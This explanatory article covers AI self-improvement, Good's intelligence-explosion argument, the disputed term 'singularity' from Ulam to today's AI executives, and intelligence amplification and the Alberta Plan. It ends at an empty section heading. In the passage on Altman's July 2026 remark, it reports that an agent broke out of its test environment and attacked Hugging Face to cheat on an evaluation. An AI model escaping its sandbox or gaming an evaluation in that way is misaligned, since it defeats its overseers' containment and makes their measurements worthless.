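# Self-improving AI, the singularity and the intelligence explosion

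## What are self-improvement, an intelligence explosion and a singularity?

In artificial intelligence, self-improvement is any process by which an AI system makes itself, or its successor, more capable. It can happen at any speed, from one percent a year to a doubling in a day. One possible result is an intelligence explosion, a period in which improvements build on each other and AI capability grows much faster than before. Many people call that period, or the moment it begins, "the singularity". The statistician I. J. Good set out the idea of an intelligence explosion in the 1960s, long before any machine could have attempted it. The question is now practical because AI systems do part of the work of building AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describe that work at two of the leading AI companies, but neither describes a system that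 builds its own successor unaided.

An agent is a system that pursues a goal by observing its situation, choosing an action, observing the result and repeating the cycle. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) counts a language model as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when it answers once and stops. The paper calls everything around the model (its instructions, tools, memory and control code) the harness. A reward is a number that scores how well an action or result served the goal. Weights are the numbers inside a model, often billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts those weights using examples or rewards.

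Compute is the computing power available for training, running and experimenting with AI systems. Better methods can reduce the amount needed. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave an example in a video for investors that Willison (2026) transcribed. If a model of a certain ability takes 100 units of compute to train, a method four times as efficient trains it with 25. With all 100 units, the same method could train a model that would otherwise have needed 400. An AI system that discovers such methods therefore effectively increases the supply of compute without new chips.

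### Five processes with one name

Researchers use the term "self-improvement" for at least five different processes. An imaginary coding agent, a program that finds and fixes bugs in software, is enough to show how they differ.

The agent may simply learn its task. It attempts thousands of repairs, automatic tests score each attempt, and training adjusts the weights so that successful kinds of repair become more likely. Afterwards the agent repairs more faults than before. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) treats a correction as lasting improvement only if it changes something the agent will use again, such as its weights or its harness, so fixing a mistake in one repair would not count.

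The agent may also learn to learn better, which researchers call meta-learning. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes this as improving a learning procedure with experience from many tasks. Suppose the coding agent moves to a new programming language every month. Ordinary learning makes it better at the current language, while meta-learning uses the record of all the earlier languages to adjust the learning procedure. For instance, it might change the step size, which sets how far a weight moves in response to one error. After twelve languages, the agent might master a thirteenth in a tenth of the attempts.

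Since the agent writes code and its harness is code, it can rewrite its own harness. It might add a memory of past faults, or a rule that every repair must pass the tests twice, without changing its weights. Chen and colleagues regard this as the most concrete case of an agent rewriting itself, because people can read the changes to the harness.

A coding agent can also do research that produces a better successor, by working on the code that trains the next model. Anthropic gives each of its new models a small version of this job. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Improvements can also pass to the next model through data. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that reached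 superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go by distilling what one version had worked out into the next.

Or the agent may make a human researcher more effective. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave the problem to Claude, the company's model, which traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting in about two hours. The company estimates that the same work would have taken two to three days without Claude. At OpenAI, researchers delegate coding and troubleshooting to agents all day, but people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. In 2025 Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, described the middle ground between helping researchers and replacing them as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy" (quoted in Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*).

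### Which of the five form a loop

Self-improvement forms a loop when the part of a system that produces improvements also gets better. Liu and colleagues call this part the improver. It proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. An agent can become far more capable while its improver stays the same, in which case later rounds of improvement start with no better tools than the first.

Learning a task doesn't change the training procedure, so it doesn't form a loop on its own. Meta-learning does change the procedure, but usually through a second, fixed procedure written by engineers. Rewriting the program forms a loop only if the part that writes the changes can also be changed. According to *Hyperagents* (2026), most self-improving systems keep that part fixed, and adding another system to improve it moves the same problem up a level, as does each system added after that. *Hyperagents*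 proposes a single program that contains both the part that does the task and the part that makes the changes, and that can edit either. Even so, an agent's skill at repairing other people's software has to carry over to redesigning agents, and it may not.

When an AI agent does research on its successor, this forms a loop if the successor takes over the research and does it better. Agents that help human researchers also form a loop, because better agents help people build better agents, which then help them more. The work people still do limits how fast this second loop can run.

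Recursive self-improvement is self-improvement in which each gain makes the system better at producing the next one. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made a similar distinction in 2015, as *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes. "Weak" recursive self-improvement finds gains within a fixed algorithm and has diminishing returns, while the "strong" kind improves the system's ability to improve. Other definitions are looser. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires only that a system take part in modifying itself, keep the change, and use the revised version for further work and improvement.

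Still other definitions of recursive self-improvement depend on how little people are involved. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and Fortune (2026) explained it to general readers as AI building the next generation "with little human intervention". But autonomy is separate from compounding, since gains could shrink each year in a laboratory with no people and grow in one where people and agents work together. A company that announces progress toward recursive self-improvement may therefore be reporting how much its AI does alone, without saying whether the gains are growing.

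A closed loop does not guarantee acceleration either. Genewein and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, whose gains from repeated self-play diminished until its performance leveled off.

### Good's argument of 1965

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gives the classic argument that a loop of this kind would lead to runaway improvement. The argument is only a few lines long and can be set out as follows.

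1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that far surpasses any human being in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines better than any that people can design, and better than itself.
4. Those machines could do the same in their turn, and so could the machines they designed.
5. Machine intelligence would therefore grow explosively and leave human intelligence far behind.

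Good concluded that once people had built an ultraintelligent machine, they would never need to invent anything else, as long as it was docile enough to explain how they could control it. He thought someone would probably build one in the twentieth century. Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he had guessed 1978.

Good argued that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from machines that "could design even better machines". The weak point in his argument is the unstated premise that each improvement makes the next one at least as easy to achieve. Better machines are better designers, but their job is also harder, because they have to improve on a better machine and the simplest improvements may already be in place. Suppose every improvement adds ten percent to a machine's ability, the first takes a year, and each one after that takes twice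 as long as the one before. Every machine still designs a better one, as Good said, but the tenth improvement takes 512 years, and after more than a thousand years in total the latest machine is about 2.6 times as capable as the first.

Good did offer reasons for optimism about cost. In 1965 he thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. In 1962 he had supposed that going from a small lizard's intelligence to a baby's would multiply the expense many times over, and that going from there to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage. Both remarks concern the first ultraintelligent machine, and give no reason to expect the tenth or the hundredth generation to be as cheap. He also considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling and judged it "odds on" that it does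 not, but the machines in the example above have no ceiling either. An editor of the 1962 volume addressed the difficulty more directly in a note to Good's essay, which said that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them.

Good's premise is also only a minimum requirement for an intelligence explosion. If each ten percent gain takes as long as the last, progress continues at the same pace. It speeds up only if each gain comes sooner than the one before. Whether AI research behaves like that is an empirical question that can't be settled by defining ultraintelligence.

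In his 1962 essay, Good used "explosive" in a fairly modest sense, to mean "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". Similarly, an intelligence explosion is a period in which recursive self-improvement makes AI capability grow much faster than before, so that years of progress take months or less. The growth doesn't have to become infinite, and it can end.

### Steady, exponential and faster-than-exponential growth

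How fast is "explosive"? Imagine three systems that begin with a capability of 1 and have all reached 2 after two years.

| Time | Steady growth | Exponential growth | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 years | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 years | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 3.75 years | 2.9 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 4 years | 3 | 4 | no finite value |

Steady growth adds the same amount each year, here half a unit. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor over each equal period, here doubling every two years, so the amount added keeps rising while the doubling time stays the same. In the last column, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, so an unlimited number of doublings fits in before the end of the fourth year. This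 is called a finite-time singularity, meaning that the growth curve reaches infinity at a definite date.

In a 2018 lecture at the University of Notre Dame, Jeff Speaks worked through an example from the philosopher David Chalmers. A machine with an IQ of 150 takes two years to build a successor that is ten percent more intelligent and twice as fast, and each successor does the same. Because each machine thinks twice as fast as its maker, it needs half the time to build the next one. The IQ reaches 165 after two years, 182 after three and 220 after three and three-quarters, and it grows without limit as the end of the fourth year approaches. The intelligence gain stays at ten percent per generation. The acceleration comes entirely from the assumptions that speed doubles every generation and that only thinking speed determines how long each machine takes to build the next.

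Growth can be faster than any exponential and still never become infinite. If the first doubling takes one year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, the fourth a quarter, and so on, then ten doublings take just under three years and a thousand take about seven and a half. But there is no date by which all the doublings have happened, because one plus a half plus a third and so on eventually passes any number. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) tabulates growth laws that become infinite by a finite date and others that don't. An intelligence explosion could follow either kind of faster-than-exponential growth, or a plain exponential much steeper than today's.

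A short record may not show which kind of growth is under way. The first two rows of the table are the same in every column, and the columns differ only in later rows. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) similarly argues that existing exponential trends in real data are fully consistent with a model that ends in a singularity. Those trends are equally consistent with models without one.

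World population followed such a curve for several centuries, growing faster than exponentially. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) measures this by the growth time, which is how long the population would need, at its current rate, to become about 2.7 times as large. Some ten thousand years ago the growth time was roughly constant at 2,800 years, which is ordinary exponential growth. Three hundred years ago it was 300 years, and two hundred years ago it was 200. Had this pattern continued to the present, the growth time would have fallen below a human lifespan and then to zero, but the population left the curve. Genewein and colleagues expect the same of finite systems in general, because obstacles usually slow growth well before the singular date and bend the curve into an S. They add that nobody knows at what level this would happen once AI automates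 AI research, and if it happens late, an intelligence explosion could come first.

A singularity has an exact meaning in mathematics. When a forecast contains one, it mostly marks the date by which the model must have failed. In discussions of AI, the word has no agreed meaning. People use it for an intelligence explosion, the start of AI self-improvement, a limit beyond which nobody can predict, or growth that becomes infinite at a finite date. Genewein and colleagues observe that it now commonly covers any rapid takeoff, even one whose mathematics contains no singularity. So someone who says the singularity has begun may be predicting infinite growth, or may only be reporting that a coding agent helped train its successor.

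## Why is the word "singularity" disputed?

The word entered discussions of technology through *John von Neumann*, an obituary by Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, a mathematician and computing pioneer, about how technology kept accelerating and changing human life. The trend seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", Ulam wrote, beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. He gave the idea only one sentence, and it is unclear from it which of the two men chose the word. Neither that sentence nor the surrounding passage mentions intelligent machines.

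"Essential singularity" is a technical term that both men would have known. The function 1/x has a simpler kind of singularity at zero. It is 10 when x is a tenth, 100 when x is a hundredth, and so on without limit. The function e^(1/x) has an essential singularity at zero. As x approaches zero, the function grows to infinity from the positive side but falls to zero from the negative side. If x can be a complex number, the function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value within any region around zero, however small. Ulam's remark is too short to show whether he meant the distinction, but later writers divided along similar lines, with some using "singularity" for runaway growth and others for a point beyond which nobody can predict.

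Von Neumann's own worry seems to have been that the planet was too small. In his 1955 Fortune article *Can we survive technology*, he wrote that the industrial revolution had stayed safe by spreading over ever more territory, but had run out of room in the twentieth century.

### Vinge's version

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) connected the word with artificial minds. He quoted Ulam's sentence and said that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress. Vinge thought that without superhuman intelligence, such progress would bring only a glut of technical riches.

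Vinge starts with four ways technology might produce a greater-than-human intelligence: computers could become superhumanly intelligent, large networks could "wake up" together with their users, people could merge closely with their machines, or biologists could improve the human brain. Whichever came first, the new intelligence would drive progress faster than people can, and would probably create still greater intelligences in even less time. Vinge compared this to the arrival of human beings. In natural selection, solutions are tested by whether animals live or die, while people can test them in imagination, often thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations even faster would be as far beyond people as people are beyond other animals, and Vinge wrote that at that point "our models must be discarded".

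Vinge adopted Good's feedback loop as the cause and added a limit to prediction as the consequence. He never quite settled which of these "singularity" meant. In one passage he calls superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity", and in another he says the essence is the "intellectual runaway" that follows from it.

Vinge was more careful about evidence. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and he listed symptoms of its approach, such as machines taking over higher and higher levels of work and radical ideas becoming commonplace in months rather than decades. He also said that if no singularity was coming, computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. The symptoms are weak evidence, since ordinary progress could produce them too, but the hardware prediction is a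 real test, and few later users of the word have offered one.

### Kurzweil's dates and Yudkowsky's three schools

The futurist Ray Kurzweil made the word famous with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In it he predicted human-level AI around 2029 and something close to a merger of people and computers around 2045. According to an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, he did this by finding technologies that had improved exponentially, such as computer chips, gene sequencing and brain scanning, and projecting the curves forward.

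An exponential curve, however, has no singular point. Take a quantity that doubles every year. Ten years ago it was about a thousandth of what it is now, and in ten years it will be about a thousand times as large. Seen from today, the curve looks flat in the past and nearly vertical in the future, but it looked the same a decade ago and will look the same a decade from now. The shape of the curve therefore can't supply a date such as 2045, so a forecaster has to choose a threshold, for example the computing power of a human brain, and work out when the curve will cross it.

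The meanings of "singularity" had diverged so much that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a stronger claim.

The school of accelerating change, which includes Kurzweil, holds that technology speeds up its own development, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that this change follows curves smooth enough to predict when new inventions will arrive. The event horizon school, to which Yudkowsky assigned Vinge, holds that minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because anyone who could predict the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue would have to play as well as it does. The intelligence explosion school, which includes Good and Yudkowsky himself, holds that intelligence produces technology,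 and that technology which improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

Yudkowsky observed that the three schools' core claims support each other, while their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who extends the trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that the future is predictable, which the event horizon school denies. They also assume that the trend will keep its old pace after faster minds take over the work, which the explosion school denies.

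A few imaginary cases show how far apart the meanings are.

| Situation | Has AI self-improvement begun? | Is it an intelligence explosion? | Is it a limit to prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools make AI research ten percent faster, and the gain never grows | Yes | No | No |
| AI systems do ten years of AI research in one, on a curve that forecasters drew beforehand | Yes | Yes | No |
| People build a machine far cleverer than themselves, which nobody can predict and which fails to build a better one | No | No | Yes |

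People have used "singularity" in the sense given in each column, so each of these situations counts as a singularity under some definitions but not others. None of them meets a fourth definition, growth that becomes infinite at a finite date, which the table leaves out.

Writers even disagree about what Kurzweil meant. Yudkowsky put him among the people who think they can predict the future. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026), Fortune reporter Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez described Kurzweil's singularity as an unmistakable break after which technological progress becomes impossible to predict.

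### What AI executives mean by it

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". In physics, an event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can escape. Yudkowsky had earlier used the phrase for the school that calls the future unpredictable. Jeremy Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took Altman to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself, and reported a heated argument on social media over whether AI had reached that point.

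Kahn's reading fits the essay's description of the use of AI tools in AI research as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". But most of the essay is closer to Kurzweil's view. It says the singularity "happens bit by bit" and that progress follows "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. That describes an ordinary exponential and would have been just as accurate in 2015.

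Altman also made predictions with dates. He wrote that systems that could find novel insights would probably arrive in 2026, and that robots that could do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. The 2026 prediction has come true. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that by August of that year OpenAI's Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Still, this doesn't show whether a takeoff has started, because AI that improved at an unchanging pace could also have reached that level in 2026. The essay offers a better test when it says that the rate of progress will be very different if AI lets people do a decade's research in a year, or in a month. To turn this into a forecast, Altman would have to name the year and say how to measure a decade's worth of research.

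In July 2026 Altman went further and said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". A few days earlier, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of its test environment, reached the internet and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was not a singularity. He said a singularity requires an AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself, whereas these models were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson's conditions are clear enough to check, but they concern control. An AI system could meet both without ever improving, and a fully obedient system could still take part in an intelligence explosion.

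Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now competes with it, had been making the same claim since January 2026. In August he justified it by saying that AI is "already superhuman at many things". That is true, but it is much too easy a criterion to meet, since pocket calculators were superhuman at arithmetic half a century ago. Good's definition required a machine to surpass people in all intellectual activities. Musk would need to say which activities count and how many are enough.

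Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, prefers to say that we are "standing in the foothills of the singularity". The metaphor implies that progress will speed up. Without a date, though, no result could count against this prediction, because after a slow year one could still say that the faster progress is yet to come.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic avoids the word "singularity" and speaks of "the AI exponential", according to Axios. This is the easiest of the phrases to test once someone names the quantity that is growing, because exponential growth has a constant doubling time. If the doubling time lengthens, growth is slower than exponential, and if it shortens, growth is faster.

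Axios defined the singularity as the moment when machines "begin accelerating their own evolution", and reported in the same article that the industry had not reached full recursive self-improvement. Testing whether that moment has come requires comparing the pace of AI research with what it would have been without AI's help. The evaluation group METR published such an estimate for Anthropic in November 2026. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Eryk Salvaggio, 2026) summarized it as a doubled rate of progress, with most of the acceleration due to AI and substantial uncertainty about that share. But the definition sets no minimum speed-up, so an increase of one percent would satisfy it. The first compilers and circuit-design programs would too, because engineers have used such programs to build better computers for decades, so the singularity by this definition may have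 happened before the publication of the essay that made it famous.

Others put the singularity at the end of the process. The editor's introduction to Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, describes a widespread belief that self-improving AI will "take off" and create a singularity. People who hold this belief may think the takeoff has not started yet. By Altman's account, it started in 2025 and he was in the singularity a year later.

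### Objections to the word

The mathematical objection is that nothing real becomes infinite. Known physics doesn't allow even exponential growth to continue forever. Computing needs matter, and even a civilization spreading in all directions at the speed of light would reach a volume that grows only with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential. These limits rule out a literal singularity, where growth becomes infinite in a finite time, but Good and Vinge never predicted one. Vinge used the word roughly as a physicist might, for a point where existing theory stops working. An intelligence explosion could also happen well before physical limits slowed it.

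A related complaint is that a singularity is a point, while its believers increasingly describe a period. LessWrong lists "a period of rapid change" as one of the word's meanings. Critics ask why a gradual change along a smooth curve should be called a singularity. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that recursive self-improvement won't start at an exact moment. He still thinks it useful to speak of a point where it has "clearly begun in earnest". By then people are increasingly out of the loop, progress is accelerating, and there is reason to expect the acceleration to continue through what would once have been many years of progress. That reply is reasonable, since historians date the Industrial Revolution loosely and nobody doubts that it happened. But it only justifies having a word for the beginning, and "takeoff" would serve equally well.

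The objection to Vinge's own sense of the word, a point past which we can't predict, is that such points are common in history. Few people in the 1440s foresaw a society in which most people could read, and few in the 1980s foresaw teenagers spending their evenings on social media. Even in the short term, nobody can say where the stock market will be next month or what the weather will be in the spring.

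Defenders answer that these are cases of limited ignorance. Investors can't predict a price, but they know how much prices usually vary. Climate scientists disagree about future warming by only a few degrees. Vinge claimed that people would be unable to predict even the range of outcomes, including whether human beings would still exist. This makes his claim stronger than the critics allow, but it also makes the "absolutely unpredictable" version hard to believe. Someone who can't predict a single move by Deep Blue can still predict that it will win. Similarly, we may be unable to guess how a superhuman mind would pursue a goal but still know that it needs energy and is subject to the laws of physics. A weaker claim, that the period anyone can forecast with confidence should shrink as a singularity approaches, would be testable. Vinge thought he could already see this among science fiction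 writers, who had once set their unimaginable futures millions of years ahead but now ran into them much sooner.

### One mind or many

Discussions of the singularity often assume that one machine improves itself until it far surpasses everything else. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), members of a Google research team that studies the nature of intelligence, call this picture "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption" in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They argue, partly from history, that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds and did not require individual brains to improve. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the social group. Language let each generation build on the last without rediscovering everything. Writing, law and bureaucracy stored knowledge in institutions, so a Sumerian scribe could keep the grain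 accounts without understanding the economy they served.

The rest of the case comes from AI models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In earlier experiments on two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, Evans and colleagues found that the reasoning often reads like a debate between different points of view, with questions, checks and corrections. When the researchers strengthened this conversational pattern, accuracy on hard problems changed with it, which suggests that the debate partly accounts for the models' accuracy. Nobody had trained the models to argue with themselves, but training that rewarded only correct answers was enough to increase the habit.

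From this they conclude that the next explosion will look more like a growing city than a single mind getting smarter, with billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents working in shifting combinations. Agents can already copy themselves, divide up a task and merge the results. They think the idea of a "monolithic singularity" leads governments to write policies against a technology that may never exist, when governments should be designing institutions for this mixed society. They want agents to have well-defined roles like those of judge, attorney and jury, which allow a courtroom to work whoever fills them.

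The argument is a good reason to doubt the picture of a lone genius in a box, but it has little bearing on how fast an intelligence explosion would be. Past leaps in intelligence were social, and most were also slow, because people had to be born, taught and persuaded. Agents that copy themselves in seconds avoid those delays, so a society of agents might produce an explosion faster than a single system could. The debates inside a reasoning model are also ambiguous evidence. They show that good reasoning can resemble a conversation, but not that it requires more than one system, since they take place within a single model.

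The objection also doesn't apply to everyone who uses the word. In one of Vinge's four routes, a computer network and its users together become a superhuman intelligence, and he expected a strongly superhuman intelligence to be a society of competent parts. Evans and colleagues end their paper by saying that the intelligence explosion "is already here", in debating models, in workplaces that combine people with AI, and in agents that copy themselves. They give no growth rate. They replace one mind with many and also drop the claim that years of progress will take months, which is what made Good's idea an explosion.

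### Prophecy and marketing

Many critics think the word has religious overtones. In *A New Age of Mathematics Has Arrived*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) sees a "chiliastic rapture cribbed from science fiction" behind the development of AI. Chiliasm is the belief in a coming thousand-year kingdom. Vinge's founding essay gives this reading some support. He wrote of "transcendental events", considered immortality, and closed with the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes when it has outgrown our comprehension. Vinge also reported a colleague's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making predictions like his for thirty years.

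Yudkowsky knew of the criticism in 2007 and listed it as a "dreaded fourth meaning", in which some crazy nerds believe that something huge and unspecified is about to happen. He answered that a school of thought needs premises and a conclusion, and that each of the three schools has them. This answer works for essays that set out an argument, but not for the bare claim "We are in the Singularity", because the listener has to supply the premises.

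The complaint about commercial motives has grown sharper as AI companies have grown. Salvaggio calls the intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom, and stresses the word "boom". He wrote this in the week Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. He also pointed out that Anthropic had removed the evidence METR found most useful from METR's published report, on the ground that it might help competitors. Start-ups have raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI. When someone announcing a singularity has a financial motive, that is a good reason to ask them for a number and a date. The motive doesn't make the claim false, though, and Vinge had no AI company to promote in 1993.

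### What to call it instead

Some proposed alternatives to "singularity" are more precise. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research group Forethought, names explosions after the feedback loops that drive them. In a software intelligence explosion, better AI software alone is enough to keep progress accelerating. An AI-technology explosion also needs AI to improve chip design, and a full-stack explosion needs it to improve chip manufacturing as well. These terms make it clear what to measure, so people who disagree about one of these explosions are disagreeing about the world rather than about definitions.

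Some other proposed terms contain their own predictions. The essay *Lossy self-improvement* suggests its title as a name for what will happen instead of recursive self-improvement. It argues that AI models will become central to their own development, but that friction will cancel much of the gain, because adding more agents and computing power to a problem produces more and more repetition. It expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, by Jason Weston and Foerster (2025), proposes "co-improvement", in which companies build AI to do research together with people and both become more capable. The two researchers, who work at Meta, recommend this as a safer and more achievable goal, not as a forecast.

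The meaning of "recursive self-improvement", a common replacement for "singularity", is also disputed. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in the phrase is. In February 2026 the policy writer Dean Ball published an essay, *On Recursive Self-Improvement*, that applied the term to something already under way, as the leading American laboratories had begun to automate large parts of their research and engineering. The newsletter *Monday AI Radar 12* recommended the essay and announced that "the intelligence explosion has begun", arguing that AI was meaningfully accelerating its own development. By November Ball had written a post about the terminology of recursive self-improvement and how to approach it, which Mowshowitz discussed in his survey of new forecasts.

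Mowshowitz suggests asking "time until what?" and treating the possible answers separately. An AI system might take over AI research, change the physical world, and bring about a "Point of No Return", after which human decisions no longer affect the outcome, all in different years. Each of these events can happen without the next, and a forecaster can be right about one and wrong about the others.

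Defenders of the word "singularity" still value it for connecting these events. Yudkowsky's three core claims fit together: technology speeds up, at some point it improves the intelligence that produces it, and the result is a world that earlier experience doesn't describe. Vinge thought the last step mattered most and compared it to the rise of humankind. The replacement terms mostly leave it out. "The AI exponential" describes a curve and "software intelligence explosion" describes a cause, so someone could accept both and still expect to recognize the world afterwards.

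## What is intelligence amplification, and why is it the last step of the Alberta Plan?

Intelligence amplification (IA) means using one agent to increase another's ability to perceive, make decisions or think. The other agent may be a person or a machine. Two of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence were versions of IA: people merging with machines, and a computer network becoming superhumanly intelligent together with its users. The idea dates from the 1950s. In 2022 three researchers in Alberta made it the last step of the Alberta Plan, their plan for building artificial intelligence, which raises the question of whether that step is what others call the singularity.

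### Early proposals

In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby compared amplifying intelligence to amplifying physical power. A workman's muscles supply about a tenth of a horsepower, but an engine can give him a thousand. Ashby wrote that an intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million.

He thought such a machine would have to amplify selection, because ideas are easy to produce. By his calculation, the colliding molecules in a cubic centimeter of air, read as a code, spell out a particular correct equation more than a hundred thousand times a second, along with vastly more nonsense. A mathematician, unlike the air, can pick out the correct equation.

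Ashby expected critics to reply that a machine can select only what its designer made it select, and so can never do more than the designer. He answered that selection can happen in two stages. Suppose you know two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decide to call Green. Choosing between the two is one bit of selection. Your secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is 15.6 bits. In the same way, an engineer can choose a goal and build a machine that tries one arrangement after another until the goal is met. Ashby's own machine, the Homeostat, had four connected boxes, each with a needle, and kept changing its settings until all four needles rested in the middle. He had given it about 300,000 random combinations to draw on, without knowing which would work.

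This reply also helps Good's argument, which depends on machines being able to outdo their designers. But random search is slow. The equation in the air is one of roughly ten billion trillion strings of the same length, and a machine that tested a million strings a second would need about 300 million years to test them all. Ashby then discussed ways of shortening the search.

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider was more interested in the person using the machine. In 1957 he recorded how he spent his working hours, and described the result in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. Once, he spent several hours putting six sets of measurements into comparable form, then saw the answer in a few seconds. He was embarrassed to find that he often chose what to work on by whether the clerical work was feasible.

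Licklider therefore proposed a partnership. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the calculating, plotting and searching, quickly enough to take part while the person was still thinking. By his figures, a computer that did the 85 percent instantly would have let him work at most 6.7 times as fast, because the other 15 percent would take as long as before. He had studied only himself, and he hoped his habits weren't typical.

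Licklider also expected the partnership to be temporary, because machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most kinds of thinking. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines alone would not do much thinking of military value before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added, "The 15 may be 10 or 500".

In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart wrote *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force. Like Licklider, he wanted to make people more capable. Ashby had instead wanted a machine that could solve problems beyond human ability, without its builders having to become more intelligent.

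### The aim and order of the Alberta Plan

*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) traces intelligence amplification to these three writers but applies it to any pair of agents, human or artificial. Richard Sutton is a founder of modern reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards. He and his coauthors wanted to understand and build long-lived agents that learn to predict and control what they sense, especially their reward, in a world far more complex than they are. They gave themselves five to ten years and set aside immediate applications.

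Alberta Plan agents would learn from ordinary experience, meaning their own observations, actions and rewards, without training sets that people have prepared. They would also run the same learning algorithms at every moment, whereas most language models' weights stay fixed after training.

Sutton calls the plan a retreat, according to the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’*. He means that researchers should go back to the simplest setting in which each problem appears and solve it there. An imaginary agent that runs a greenhouse shows how the twelve steps build on each other.

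| Steps | What the researchers develop | What the greenhouse agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Learning and representation | Learn how sun and wind affect the temperature indoors, and combine readings into new ones, such as "sunny but windy" |
| 3 to 6 | Prediction and control | Predict conditions over the coming hours, and learn when to open the vents in a job that never ends |
| 7 and 9 | Planning | Work out the likely results of opening the vents before doing it, and choose which possibilities to examine |
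| 8, 10 and 11 | Complete prototypes | Combine these abilities, and set itself subtasks such as drying the air |
| 12 | Intelligence amplification | Help a grower, or another agent, to make better decisions faster |

Sutton and colleagues introduce the hard issues early, in their simplest form. In step 1, the agent has a fixed set of inputs and only has to learn how much weight to give each one. Because the right weights keep changing, it can never stop learning, and it has to adjust its own step sizes as it goes. In step 2, it also constructs new inputs. From step 7 on, the agent learns a model of what its actions lead to and uses it to plan.

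Step 8 combines the earlier steps into a complete agent, but its model predicts only one moment ahead, and the three researchers warn that the result may be weak "and perhaps not all that impressive". Step 10 lets the agent think in larger units. It picks a useful feature of its situation, such as dry air, and makes reaching it a subtask. It then learns how to do the subtask and what usually follows, and uses that knowledge in its plans. The agent in step 11, called Oak, also keeps checking which of these pieces are useful and replaces those that aren't.

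The steps of the Alberta Plan don't have to be followed strictly in order. Nobody can build a complete agent without the abilities it needs, or know which abilities those are until one has been built. Sutton and colleagues therefore recommend working on the abilities and the complete agent at the same time, and accept that some of the effort will be wasted.

### What step 12 requires

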